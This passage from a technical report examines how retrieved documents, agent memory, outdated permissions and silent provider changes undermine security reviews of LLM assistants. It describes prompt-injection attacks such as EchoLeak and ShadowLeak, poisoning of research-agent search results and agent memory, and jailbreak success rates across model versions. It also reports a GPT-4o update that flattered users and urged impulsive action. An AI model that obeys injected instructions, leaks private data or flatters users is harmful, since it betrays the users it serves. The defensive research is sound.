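| GPT-4o | 3.6 | 11.4 | 38.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3 | 0.7 | 6.8 |
| Gemma 7B | 3.4 | 2.2 | 15.9 |
| Zephyr | 38.5 | 36.7 | 76.9 |

Unsafe documents were more likely to lead to an unsafe response, but they were so rare that 82 per cent of Llama 3 8B's unsafe responses followed safe documents. In one example, the model turned a passage about police use of GPS trackers into advice on evading pursuit. In others, it added harmful details from its training, although it had been told to use only the documents. An and colleagues suspect that a request to summarise sources doesn't resemble the requests that developers train models to refuse.

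Gemma's low figures may partly reflect its poor use of documents. On harmless questions with documents, it answered only 42.5 per cent correctly and refused 22.2 per cent, so the same weakness may have kept it from giving some harmful answers. Replacing it with a better model could remove that accidental protection.

In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) separated the possible causes by giving five open models 346 harmful questions under four conditions: no documents, a document that contained the answer, documents on the same topic without the answer, and unrelated documents on subjects such as birds and gardens. They supplied the documents directly so that a model wouldn't look safe just because the retriever had missed the dangerous one. They counted a response as harmful if at least two of three classifiers flagged it.

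All five models gave the most harmful responses when a document contained the answer, and the fewest with unrelated documents. Indira Saravanan and Fraser also measured how often a response conveyed the content of the harmful reference answer. This is a measure of accuracy, so it also counts some correct responses that the classifiers didn't flag as harmful:

| Model | No documents (%) | Answer in document (%) | Same topic, no answer (%) | Unrelated documents (%) |
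|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 25.7 | 74.9 | 8.7 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4 | 41.3 | 4.3 | 0.3 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 26.0 | 90.7 | 18.8 | 0.9 |
| Phi 4 14B | 10.4 | 41.0 | 12.7 | 3.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 15.9 | 82.9 | 17.3 | 2.3 |

The two studies found different effects from documents that are on topic but don't contain the answer. In the earlier one, safe documents raised the share of unsafe responses for most models. In the later one, such documents clearly raised the share of harmful responses for Qwen and slightly raised it for Phi. For Gemma, Llama and Ministral, the share was about the same as without documents, or lower.

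The two studies' results may differ because they used different kinds of documents. An and colleagues counted a set of documents as safe unless both of their judges rated the same paragraph harmful, so a safe set could still contain innocent-looking details that help with the answer. Indira Saravanan and Fraser had a model check that their on-topic documents did not contain the answer. The studies also used different models and questions, and the later one left out requests for specialised advice, such as legal advice, and requests to write harmful texts. Safe documents seem to weaken refusals in some models, but the average effect is probably smaller than the first study suggests.

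Neither study tested the large commercial models of 2026. Indira Saravanan and Fraser avoided commercial models because the questions would have violated the providers' terms of service. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's low figures show that the effect can be small in a well-trained model, but GPT-4o's figures are a reason not to assume that it will be.

Indira Saravanan and Fraser also recorded why a model refused. Without documents, Phi declined a question about causing fatal car accidents because the request was harmful. With documents about gardening, it replied that they didn't contain the information. Both responses are safe when tested, but the second may last only until somebody adds a document that contains the answer. If the shop's assistant declines to explain how to misuse a cleaning product because no manual covers it, a supplier's new safety data sheet could supply the answer. A review that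 counts both kinds of refusal as a pass will overstate how likely the result is to hold after the next index refresh.

Retrieval can also make an attack fail. An and colleagues found that prompts which jailbroke a model without retrieved documents stopped working when the model had them. Even prompts adapted to particular documents worked less well in testing, because the attack text can change which documents the retriever fetches. A tester who replays old attack texts after an index refresh may therefore see them fail even though new ones would succeed.

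### Outdated permissions

Suppose the shop gives its employees a second assistant that searches internal files, including salaries and disciplinary records. The file system controls who may read each file. An index usually holds copies of the files' text, so it also needs a copy of the permissions, and that copy can go out of date.

Microsoft's *Propagating SharePoint Document Permissions to AI Search and RAG Pipelines* (2026) describes the problem of outdated permissions in a customer project with highly sensitive files in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing system. If an employee loses access to a file, the assistant may keep showing them its content until the next indexing run, which can be almost a day later if the indexer runs nightly. The engineers suggest running the indexer more often or triggering an update when permissions change. The customer accepted a limited delay.

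Some permission changes don't reach the index even at its next run. According to Microsoft's documentation for a preview feature of its Azure search service, versions before May 2026 recorded a SharePoint file's permissions only when they first indexed it. The newer version picks up later changes to permissions set on an individual file, but it misses changes to permissions that files inherit from a folder or site unless an administrator requests a refresh. The automatic update therefore misses the removal of a former team member from a shared folder, which is an ordinary way to end access.

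According to the same documentation, every chunk must carry its own copy of the permissions because the search checks them chunk by chunk. An engineer who changes how the program splits documents is therefore also working on access control, perhaps without realising it.

It also matters which software enforces the rule. *Beyond Similarity Search* (2026) reports a simulation of 1,000 queries in which application filters with typical bugs let forbidden content through twice, while a database that enforced the permissions itself let none through. That difference could be chance, but the database is still preferable because it applies the same check to every query, including those from features that the shop adds later.

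A provider's error can also expose data. In January 2026, Microsoft found that Copilot Chat, an assistant in its office software, was summarising emails that users had labelled confidential, despite policies meant to prevent this. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot*, the bug affected the Sent and Draft folders. Office 365 IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) reports that its writer learned only from a reader's comment that his organisation was affected. By the time he tested it, Microsoft's fix had arrived and Copilot withheld the content, so from that test alone he would have concluded that the policy worked.

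### EchoLeak: an attack that arrived by email

Correct permissions don't stop an attacker who can get text in front of the assistant. Researchers at Aim Security found EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), an attack of this kind on Microsoft 365 Copilot. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) explains that Copilot answers employees' questions from their mailbox, files and chats. Outsiders can't use Copilot, but they can email its users.

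The attacker sent an employee an ordinary-looking message. When the employee later asked Copilot about something else, Copilot searched only what the employee was allowed to read, but that search could retrieve the message along with internal material. The instructions in the message then led Copilot to include confidential information in a web request that reached the attacker, without the employee clicking anything.

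Microsoft's prompt injection filter missed the attack because the message read like a note to a human colleague. A reviewer who tried only more obvious injections could have correctly reported that the filter blocked them. Ravia writes that, as far as the researchers know, no customer setting could have prevented the attack. Aim sells protection against such attacks, but Microsoft accepted the finding and fixed the flaw.

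Aim reported the EchoLeak flaw in January 2025, Microsoft deployed a fix on its servers in May, and both published in June (Reddy and Gujral, 2025, *EchoLeak*). Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers. It rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5 (*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, 2026).

The fix also made earlier findings out of date, this time to customers' benefit. Microsoft has since fixed, also on its own servers, another command-injection flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, *CVE-2026-42824*. That flaw could disclose information.

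A mailbox used as a retrieval index is hard to review because strangers add to it all day. A tester can attack a copy of it, but the next message to arrive may be the first to contain an attack. It is more useful to test what happens once a hostile message is in the index, such as whether the assistant can contact outside servers at all.

### Research agents on the open web

Some applications have no index that the deployer can freeze. A deep-research agent takes a question, runs many web searches and writes a report with citations. Its sources may change between two runs of the same question, and most come from people with no connection to the deployer.

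Zhang and colleagues found that agents' searches often lead back to the same few pages that anyone can edit, such as Reddit discussions, so running many searches may not dilute a single false page. They ran 176 questions in 11 topic areas, from investment advice to restaurants, through three open research agents. User-written platforms supplied 17 to 23 per cent of all pages retrieved. One agent retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a group about comparing products.

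To test an attack without altering the real web, Zhang and colleagues modified search results before they reached the agent. They added as few as 13 words to the snippet for one page. The modified snippet reached the agent in 57 to 76 per cent of runs, and when it did, 38 to 51 per cent of reports mentioned the name it promoted. Multiplying these ranges gives an overall rate between about 22 and 39 per cent. Excluding user-written pages blocked the attack but made the reports worse, and simple detectors didn't reliably find the planted text.

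Such an agent may also have access to private data. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes ShadowLeak, an attack that worked when a user had connected ChatGPT's Deep Research feature to Gmail. The attacker sent an email with hidden instructions for the agent to find sensitive data in the inbox and visit a web address containing that data. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so the user's employer might see no trace of it on its own network. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, about two months after researchers reported it.

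### Memories that outlast their source

Many agents also write notes for themselves. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) distinguishes short-term memory, which lasts for one session, from long-term memory, which the agent stores and retrieves in later sessions. Long-term memory works much like a retrieval index, except that the agent adds entries while it runs and no one has to approve them.

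*MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on memory, gives the example of an email that tells an agent to send an invoice to an attacker. An agent without memory may leak one invoice, but an agent with memory may store the instruction as the user's preference and apply it to every later invoice. This can continue long after the email has dropped out of the text the model receives, even if the email is deleted.

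*Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) divides such an attack into three stages. The agent has to store something derived from the hostile text, retrieve it for a later question, and act on it. The probability of success in one later session is then

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{store}) \cdot P(\text{retrieve} \mid \text{store}) \cdot P(\text{act} \mid \text{retrieve}).$$

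If the probabilities that a malicious entry is stored, then retrieved, then acted on are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5 (invented figures), the attack has a 10 per cent chance of working in a single later session. But the attacker needs to get the entry stored only once. If it stays in memory for ten sessions, each with an independent 20 per cent chance that it is retrieved and acted on, the chance that the attack works at least once is $0.5 \times (1 - 0.8^{10})$, or about 45 per cent. A tester who tries only one later session would see the attack fail nine times out of ten.

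Attacks that poison an agent's memory often succeed in tests. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* reports an average success rate of 50.46 per cent across two agents. Attacks worked more often on agents that read and wrote memory more readily, and existing defences against prompt injection gave only partial protection. In *MemPoison* (2026), ten agents completed 91 to 97 per cent of tasks correctly with clean memory, but when no defence was in place, poisoned memory shifted 55 to 67 per cent of responses towards the attacker's target. Entries from tools or other agents did more damage than those from the user's own messages. Both benchmarks were built to provoke failures, so these rates don't predict how often real users would suffer an attack.

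If the shop's assistant remembered each customer, its configuration would differ from one customer to the next. A customer might write in May that a shop employee had promised refunds without photos, and the assistant might store this as a fact and retrieve it in September. A tester who opens a new account would start with an empty memory, which no returning customer has.

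## How providers change a model behind an unchanged name

Each request from the shop's software includes the name of the model the shop has chosen, such as gpt-5.4 or claude-sonnet-4-6. The provider decides which system handles requests for that name. If the provider changes the system but keeps the name, the assistant may behave differently even though nobody at the shop has changed its code, prompt or index.

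*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) calls a model change behind an unchanged name a silent update if no public disclosure links the change to a named version and a date. An organization that uses the model can also miss an announced change if nobody there reads the announcement.

### What a provider can change

People who say that a model has changed usually mean its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Several other parts of the service also affect the replies:

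| Part | What it does | What a change could do to a test result |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Determine the probability of each next token | Make any attack more or less likely to work |
| Numerical precision | Sets how coarsely the hardware rounds its calculations | Tip borderline attacks either way |
| Safety classifiers | Check messages and replies for abuse | Let through an attack that used to fail, or block one that used to work |
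| Hidden prompts | Add the provider's instructions to the deployer's | Strengthen or weaken the deployer's rules |
| Routing | Sends each request to a particular server or model | Give two users different systems under one name |
| Serving software | Encodes the input and picks the tokens of the reply | Alter replies although the weights stay the same |

Providers often quantize a model, storing its weights with fewer bits to reduce the memory and computing it needs. Together AI, a company that hosts other developers' models, serves OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b in a format called MXFP4. Abraham and Bucknall found that its competitor Groq serves the same weights at a precision it doesn't disclose. Rounding the weights usually shifts the token probabilities only slightly, but that can change whether a borderline attack succeeds, as a change in batch size did for some of the jailbreaks that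 Zahran and colleagues tested.

A tester may credit the model with blocking an attack that a classifier stopped. Microsoft's Azure service filters content by default for GPT-5 models, while OpenAI's own API lacks that filter, so an attack could fail on one and succeed on the other. OpenAI's *Changelog* describes a further check for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, in which a monitor looks for problems while an agent works and can stop the conversation for review. If OpenAI retuned that monitor, an attack it used to stop might get through, even though neither the model nor its name had changed.

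Providers edit hidden prompts for the same reasons as deployers. In January 2026, OpenAI changed the system prompt behind GPT-5.2 Instant's default personality to make it more conversational and better at adapting its tone, according to the company's *Model release notes*. The shop's employee had a similar aim with the instruction "Be warm".

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to the company's coding assistant in spring 2026. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning because some users waited so long that the program seemed frozen. On 26 March it introduced a bug that, in some sessions, deleted the model's earlier reasoning on every turn. On 16 April it added an instruction to keep replies short, and a broader set of tests later showed a 3 per cent drop on one evaluation. The model names stayed the same throughout. The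 changes did not affect customers who called the models directly through the API, but they did affect Anthropic's Agent SDK, which other companies use to build agents.

Serving software can affect a model's behavior even more directly. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026, and three days later fixed a bug in the way both models encoded images. It advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. If the shop accepted photos of broken kettles and had tested the assistant with forged ones on 23 September, its results would have come from a model with poorer image understanding than the one in service after the fix.

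### GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a change to a model's weights in unusual detail. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024, all under the same name. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it rolled out another version, which turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

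OpenAI combined several changes that each looked beneficial. One added a training reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Scores on the standard evaluations before launch were fine, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and went ahead. It didn't actively announce the update because it expected the effect to be subtle.

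Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI edited the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. Someone who tested ChatGPT from Wednesday to Monday could have used at least three combinations of weights and prompt under the name GPT-4o.

OpenAI gives no attack success rates for any of them. It seems plausible that a model which gives in to angry users would also pay more undeserved refunds, but nobody has published a measurement of that for this update. The episode does show that a provider can run its usual safety tests on a new version, pass it, and still miss a large change in behaviour, so the shop can't assume that the provider has checked the behaviour it relies on.

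### Three bugs at Anthropic

In August and September 2025, Claude's replies got worse for some users, although Anthropic hadn't meant to change the models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the problem to three overlapping bugs in the systems that serve the models.

The first began on 5 August, when about 0.8 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for an upcoming version with a much longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). On 29 August a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, sent many more there. The share peaked at 16 per cent during one hour on 31 August. About 30 per cent of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong type of server.

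Routing was "sticky", so follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first. A tester could therefore have spent a whole session on a healthy server while another customer was on a faulty one. If each new conversation had an independent 0.8 per cent chance of going wrong, a tester who opened 20 would have had an 85 per cent chance of missing the fault. If 16 per cent of conversations went wrong, the chance of missing it would fall to 3 per cent. Exposure also varied by platform, with misrouted requests peaking at 0.18 per cent on Amazon's Bedrock service and staying below 0.0004 per cent on Google Cloud.

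A separate misconfiguration on 25 August occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been rare, so Thai or Chinese characters could appear in an English answer.

The remaining bug involved numerical precision. The software picks the next token by sorting the candidates by probability and drawing from the most likely ones. On Google's TPU chips, some of these calculations ran with 16 bits and others with 32, so different chips could rank different tokens as the most probable. Sometimes the software dropped the most probable token. Anthropic added a workaround for this in December 2024 and removed it when it rewrote the code in August 2025. The workaround had been hiding a deeper fault in a fast, approximate sorting method. Once it was gone, the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

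This last bug could in principle have helped attacks succeed, because a refusal tends to start with a very probable token, and a model that can't use that token has to start its reply some other way. Anthropic's account describes worse answers in general and mentions no effect on refusals, so there is no evidence that this happened.

Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the degradation, in part because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Users began reporting it in early August, and Anthropic opened its investigation late that month. A security reviewer assessing an application between those dates would have had no reason to record the model as anything but "Claude Sonnet 4".

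### Aliases and snapshots

A deployer can reduce its exposure to these changes by calling a snapshot instead of an alias. An alias is a name that the provider can point to a different version over time, and a snapshot is an identifier meant to denote one fixed version. The two look different for OpenAI's older models, where gpt-4o is an alias and gpt-4o-2024-11-20 is a snapshot. *LLM Code Smells* (2026), a catalogue of common flaws in software that uses language models, includes calling a model only by its alias. It recommends using a fixed identifier, recording it with every run, and treating an upgrade like any other code change.

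It isn't always obvious whether a model name is an alias or a fixed snapshot. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the latest dated snapshot of that version, while claude-sonnet-4-6 is itself a snapshot. Anthropic stopped including dates in the names with its 4.6 generation. A reviewer who assumes that any undated name can later point to a different snapshot would therefore be wrong about claude-sonnet-4-6.

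OpenAI's developer documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* says that snapshots let customers lock in a version of the model so that performance and behaviour stay consistent. But the only identifier the page lists under snapshots and aliases is gpt-6-astra, which has no date and isn't labelled as either a snapshot or an alias.

OpenAI deliberately changes the model behind some other names. The alias chat-latest points to the model used in ChatGPT, and OpenAI released or updated it six times between 5 May and 24 November 2026. The company recommends other models for production use. Sometimes it moves an alias but keeps the old version available. In January 2026, for example, it pointed gpt-realtime-mini to a December snapshot and gave the dated name of the earlier snapshot for customers who still needed it.

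Google distinguishes stable, preview, latest and experimental names for its Gemini models, and says only that stable models "usually don't change". The model behind a "latest" name changes often. In January 2026 Google switched gemini-flash-latest to a preview of Gemini 3 Flash, and in May to Gemini 3.5 Flash. According to Google Cloud's *Model versions*, an auto-updated alias moves to each new stable model as soon as it is available.

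### When a version retires

A snapshot protects the shop only until the provider withdraws it. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants. Notice for previews may be as short as two weeks, and safety or compliance concerns can shorten any of these periods. For example, the snapshot gpt-5-2025-08-07 shuts down on 11 December 2026, after six months' notice and 16 months of service. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 got only three months' notice, from 14 October 2026 to 14 January 2027, and OpenAI gives no reason for the difference in its schedule.

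In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a model, and it gave exactly 60 days for Claude Haiku 3 in 2026. Anthropic also warns that models awaiting retirement are likely to be less reliable than active ones. If the shop commissions a review once a year, a model that is supported at one review can be retired well before the next.

Requests to a retired OpenAI or Anthropic model fail, so the application's operator will notice and have to choose a replacement, and can test it first. Google has recently redirected requests to a newer model instead. On 8 October 2026, it deprecated gemini-3.7-flash and began routing all requests for it to gemini-3.8-flash. The older model had become generally available only eight weeks earlier, on 13 August, with an introductory price that was to last until the end of the year. Google did the same with gemini-3.5-flash,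 whose requests now go to gemini-3.6-flash.

An assistant built on either model would have kept working, and its owner might not have noticed the change. Google published the change, but its changelog contains no earlier notice of it. An error message would have been safer, because a redirect moves customers to a model that their reviewers may never have tested.

Once a model is retired, the shop also can't test whether an attack that succeeds on the new model would have worked on the old one. Anthropic lists researchers' loss of access for comparative studies among the downsides of retiring models. A host may keep a version available longer than its developer does. Abraham and Bucknall note that Bedrock listed Claude 3 Haiku until 10 September 2026, 143 days after Anthropic had withdrawn it from its own API.

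### Do dated snapshots change too?

Developers often claim that providers secretly swap the model behind a fixed name. A post on Google's developer forum, *Did gemini-3.1-pro-preview change in July 2026?* (2026), is typical. Its writer had been classifying short audio clips in batches of 33, using the same settings since April, with randomness set to zero. The results then became less consistent, and the writer asked whether Google had swapped the model. The question is reasonable, but it isn't evidence of a swap, and a preview name is not a dated snapshot.

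Willison quotes Ted Sanders, a research manager at OpenAI, who wrote in June 2025 that the company never silently changes models and would release a changed model under a new API name. Sanders named chatgpt-4o-latest as an exception. Anthropic likewise states that the weights behind a model ID stay fixed for as long as the ID exists. Abraham and Bucknall document no case of a provider replacing the weights behind a dated snapshot, but they couldn't have confirmed one because they had no access to the weights.

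Anthropic writes that changes to the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around a model occasionally produce minor differences in behaviour under the same ID. The bugs of August 2025 show that the differences aren't always minor. Customers who had pinned a dated snapshot could also be misrouted, because Sonnet 4's name in the API was itself dated (claude-sonnet-4-20250514). In February 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.2 about 40 per cent faster by changing its serving software. It stated that the weights were the same but didn't say whether any replies had changed.

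So the common claim that a model's behaviour can change behind an unchanged name is right, but the claim that its weights change is unsupported. Pinning a snapshot is still worthwhile because it rules out a planned move to a new model version, and versions can differ widely in how well they resist attack. But a tester who records only the snapshot leaves out the provider's classifiers, routing and serving software, which no customer can pin.

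### From a safety report to the model in service

Providers publish the results of safety tests on their models. To rely on these results, a deployer needs to know that the provider tested the same system that now handles the deployer's requests. Abraham and Bucknall examined whether public information is enough to establish this. They scored nine companies that serve their own models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) and seven hosts (AWS Bedrock, Azure OpenAI, Google Vertex AI, Together AI, Groq, Fireworks AI and Replicate).

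Their scorecard has 29 questions on version names, changelogs, differences between chatbot and API, retirement, safety evaluations, reproducibility and outside monitoring, plus four for hosts. One person scored the providers using public documents and ordinary API access, and backed the scores with more than 270 pieces of evidence. The other author then audited that evidence but did not rescore the providers. Where no provider met a criterion, they looked for counterexamples.

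| What the public can find | Providers |
|---|---|
| Versioned or dated identifiers | 9 of 9 |
| A changelog or release notes | 8 of 9 |
| Safety results in numbers | 7 of 9 |
| Documentation of an identifier that customers can pin | 5 of 9 |
| A central list of which snapshot each alias points to | 2 of 9 |
| Safety-relevant changes marked in the changelog | 2 of 9 |
| A safety evaluation that names the exact snapshot tested | 1 of 9 |
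| A way to link an API response to the evaluation of that model | 0 of 9 |
| A usage policy tied to a model version | 0 of 9 |

The average total was 16.4 out of 37 points. OpenAI scored highest, with 23, and Meta lowest, with 8. Cohere's 22 points are a slightly higher percentage than OpenAI's, because two chatbot questions didn't apply to it. The totals are somewhat uncertain, because a second rater might have scored individual questions differently and Meta's API was only partly open to outsiders at the time. The zeros are more reliable, because a single counterexample would have overturned them and the search found none.

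OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 gives results for gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main. API customers could call gpt-5-2025-08-07, but the report doesn't specify which snapshot produced its results. Anthropic came closest to tying its results to the model customers use, with a report on Claude Opus 4.7 that names the released snapshot as the one tested. But some of the report's figures on dangerous capabilities are the highest across several internal versions, including some without safeguards, so they don't all describe the released model. Outsiders must also rely on Anthropic's word that the API serves the same snapshot with the same prompt and classifiers.

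This is arguably a very high bar. For a company that trusts its provider, a dated model name and the provider's promise are enough for many purposes. Abraham and Bucknall stress that a low score is not evidence of misconduct. Their result matters most to people who can't just take the provider's word, such as a regulator, or an auditor who has to sign a statement about the model.

Such people may not be free to run their own tests either. Cohere's terms forbid benchmarking outright. Five other providers ban uses that compete with their own products, and Abraham and Bucknall think these bans could plausibly extend to benchmarks. The bans on competing uses probably pose little risk to a shop that tests its own refund assistant.

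The changelogs often omit the changes a reviewer most needs to know about. Most of the nine providers reliably announce new models and prices, but only three or four (the paper gives both numbers) document changes in the behaviour of an existing version. None of the seven that also run a chatbot discloses which dated snapshot the chatbot uses.

The model behind the name deepseek-chat went through ten documented releases in the nineteen months from May 2024 to the end of the period that Abraham and Bucknall traced, or about six a year. DeepSeek listed them in its release notes, so they weren't silent updates by the paper's definition. A deployer who read the notes could have retested after each release, but one who relied on an annual review would have tested perhaps one version in six.

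Replicate identifies each deployment by a hash of its content and keeps old versions available through its API. A tester who records the hash can later check that the files in service are identical. No other company in the sample offers this. It would be harder for Anthropic, which serves each model on three kinds of chip with different software for each. A hash of the weights alone wouldn't have revealed any of the bugs of August 2025, but it would settle the argument about secretly swapped weights if outsiders could check it.

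*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a paper from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, reviews the documentation of 13 providers (seven developers and six hosts). It checks whether each provider states the exact version it evaluated, identifies the served version in a way users can see in the API, and explains clearly which changes in behaviour lead to a new evaluation or limit how far the old one applies. None of the 13 fully meets all three requirements.

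The paper also reports four small measurements of served models. Behaviour differed between endpoints that served DeepSeek V3, and between languages within a single deployment. It also varied over 30 days of repeated probing with settings meant to remove randomness. The paper cautions that nobody can cleanly attribute these differences to a cause. A reply that changes during the month could reflect new weights, a retuned classifier or a different server, and the public documentation doesn't help distinguish them. The 30-day probe is therefore evidence that served behaviour changes, but not that a provider replaced a model.

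### Why providers don't wait for their customers

A newly discovered attack is the best reason to change a system quickly and without warning. If Microsoft had announced its fix for EchoLeak in advance, it would have shown attackers where to look. Some customers would still be running the vulnerable version if they had been able to pin it. The shop wants its model to stay the same and its provider's defences to improve, but it can't fully have both.

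Most of the documented changes have more ordinary motives. Anthropic wanted to reduce long waits and wordy answers in Claude Code, and it retires old models to free capacity for new ones. OpenAI made GPT-5.2 faster. In April 2025, it edited GPT-4o's prompt on a Sunday night because restoring the old version would take longer. Few customers would have wanted OpenAI to wait for their consent, although the edit put them on another untested configuration.

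None of this explains why a provider would not disclose a change after making it. If the provider published a changelog line with the date and the part that changed, such as "safety classifier updated", the shop would know to retest and an attacker would learn very little. Abraham and Bucknall propose rules for when a change should trigger such a notice, and expect providers to resist them because of the cost, the added exposure to audits and the loss of flexibility.

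After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates to the models in ChatGPT. Its September 2026 notice about the image bug is a good example of how to announce changes in the API. In it, OpenAI named both models, dated the fix, described the affected inputs and told customers to rerun their evaluations. The entries for chat-latest give only a date and a link, so customers have to look elsewhere to find out what changed.

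## How much attack resistance differs between model versions

When a provider retires a model or redirects its requests, applications that use it end up on a newer version. Newer models tend to resist known attacks better, but an upgrade can make some attacks more likely to succeed, even if the average success rate falls. The old review may therefore no longer describe the worst case.

### Three Anthropic models under the same attacks

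Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, compared Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and its successor, Claude Fable 5.1. The study, from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence (AI4I), used 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories and tested all three models against two kinds of attack. In tree search (TAP), an attacking model writes several versions of a request, drops the weak ones and rewrites the rest based on the target's replies. In one-shot persuasion (PAP), the attacking model rewrites the request once, for instance as a hypothetical, without feedback from the target.

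An automated scorer picked out likely successes. Five judging models from five companies then checked each one, and Franco counted a jailbreak only if at least four of them called the reply harmful. With two attacks per request, each model faced 15,652 attempts. All figures are percentages:

| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, both attacks | 5.76 | 2.72 | 8.19 |
| Success, tree search | 8.52 | 5.02 | 8.75 |
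| Success, persuasion | 3.00 | 0.42 | 7.63 |
| Attempts that drew a reply | 91.0 | 56.1 | 76.4 |
| Tree search, answered attempts only | 10.13 | 9.74 | 12.07 |
| Persuasion, answered attempts only | 3.07 | 0.69 | 9.50 |

Fable 5.1 is the newest of the three and did worst. With this many attempts, chance can't explain the gaps. Fable 5 did best however many judges had to agree, but Opus 4.8 would have come last if one or two judges had been enough.

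Part of Fable 5's lead came from returning empty replies, which can't be harmful, to 44 per cent of the attempts. When it did reply, tree search worked almost as often as against Opus 4.8. A reviewer of Fable 5 would therefore have recorded many failed attacks that might have worked on a version that replied more often. But persuasion's success rates differ widely across the three models even when only the attempts they answered are counted.

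The decline in resistance from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 may partly reflect a better attacker. Franco tested Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 in the same round, so the improvement between them comes from a fair comparison. Franco tested Fable 5.1 some months later, with a newer attacking model. The model that scored replies during tree search, and so steered the attack, had also changed.

Franco objects that a better attacker should succeed more often on every measure, but tree search's success rate on child-safety requests fell from 10.2 to 5.5 per cent. The objection is reasonable for tree search but less convincing for persuasion, where the attacking model gets only one try and better writing could raise its success rate a lot. Rerunning the attacks on Fable 5 with the newer attacker would settle the question, but Franco hasn't done so and considers only the direction of the change defensible, not its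 size.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 also reports that, without a system prompt, the model gave harmful help on 5.3 per cent of plainly harmful requests, compared with 3.1 per cent for Fable 5. The company's reviewers found the newer model somewhat more susceptible to harmful requests presented as legitimate, for example as an academic exercise. With Anthropic's chatbot system prompt, which contains safety instructions, both models gave harmful help on about 0.5 per cent of plainly harmful requests. The shop's prompt deals with refunds, and nobody has measured how much of the gap it would close.

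### The same average with different weak spots

Tree search succeeded about equally often against Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1. A deployer who saw only those two averages might conclude that the upgrade had changed nothing. Franco's results by category, again in per cent, show large changes in both directions:

| Requests about | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All categories | 8.5 | 8.8 |
| Child safety | 18.6 | 5.5 |
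| Cybersecurity | 11.4 | 1.1 |
| Bias, insults and hate speech | 8.0 | 13.9 |
| Risky advice and manipulation | 5.0 | 10.9 |

The models differ even more on narrower topics. With both attacks combined, requests for help with psychological manipulation succeeded 45.6 per cent of the time against Fable 5.1. Requests to develop software exploits succeeded 21.9 per cent of the time against Opus 4.8 and never against either Fable model. Fable 5, the most resistant model overall, was the least resistant of the three to misinformation requests, which succeeded 21.7 per cent of the time.

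*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) uses the term "negative flips" for cases that a newer version handles worse although its average has improved. For attacks, the arithmetic is

$$p_{\text{new}} = p_{\text{old}} - f + b,$$

where $p_{\text{old}}$ and $p_{\text{new}}$ are the success rates before and after the upgrade, $f$ is the share of all attacks that used to work and now fail, and $b$ is the share that used to fail and now work.

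Suppose a reviewer tried 1,000 attacks on the shop's old model and 60 worked. The new model stops 50 of those but lets through 20 that used to fail. The success rate has halved, from 6 to 3 per cent, but 20 of the 30 attacks that now work are listed in the report as failures.

### Newer models against older attacks

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *JailMeter* that jailbreak success rates generally fell in newer models, most clearly within a model family. They tested 11 jailbreak methods with 60 malicious questions on 12 models, four from Meta's Llama series and eight from OpenAI's GPT series. They counted an attack as successful only if the reply answered the malicious question completely. The small model they used to judge replies agreed with human labels on 95 per cent of a set of difficult cases.

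However, many of the models tested were newer than the attacks, which Huang and colleagues produced using Llama-2-7B-Chat or GPT-4o-mini. Developers seem to have trained later models against published attack methods. Franco also made about 47,000 attempts each on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 using fixed disguises, such as encoding a request or splitting it up, and at most 0.2 per cent worked.

An attacker who starts afresh on the new model may do much better. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) tested this on four generations of Gemma, Google's family of open models. An automated search created new attacks for each generation by varying and recombining earlier ones and keeping the most successful. The final sets of attacks worked 21.3 per cent of the time on Gemma 1, 19.0 on Gemma 2, 33.7 on Gemma 3 and 12.3 on Gemma 4.

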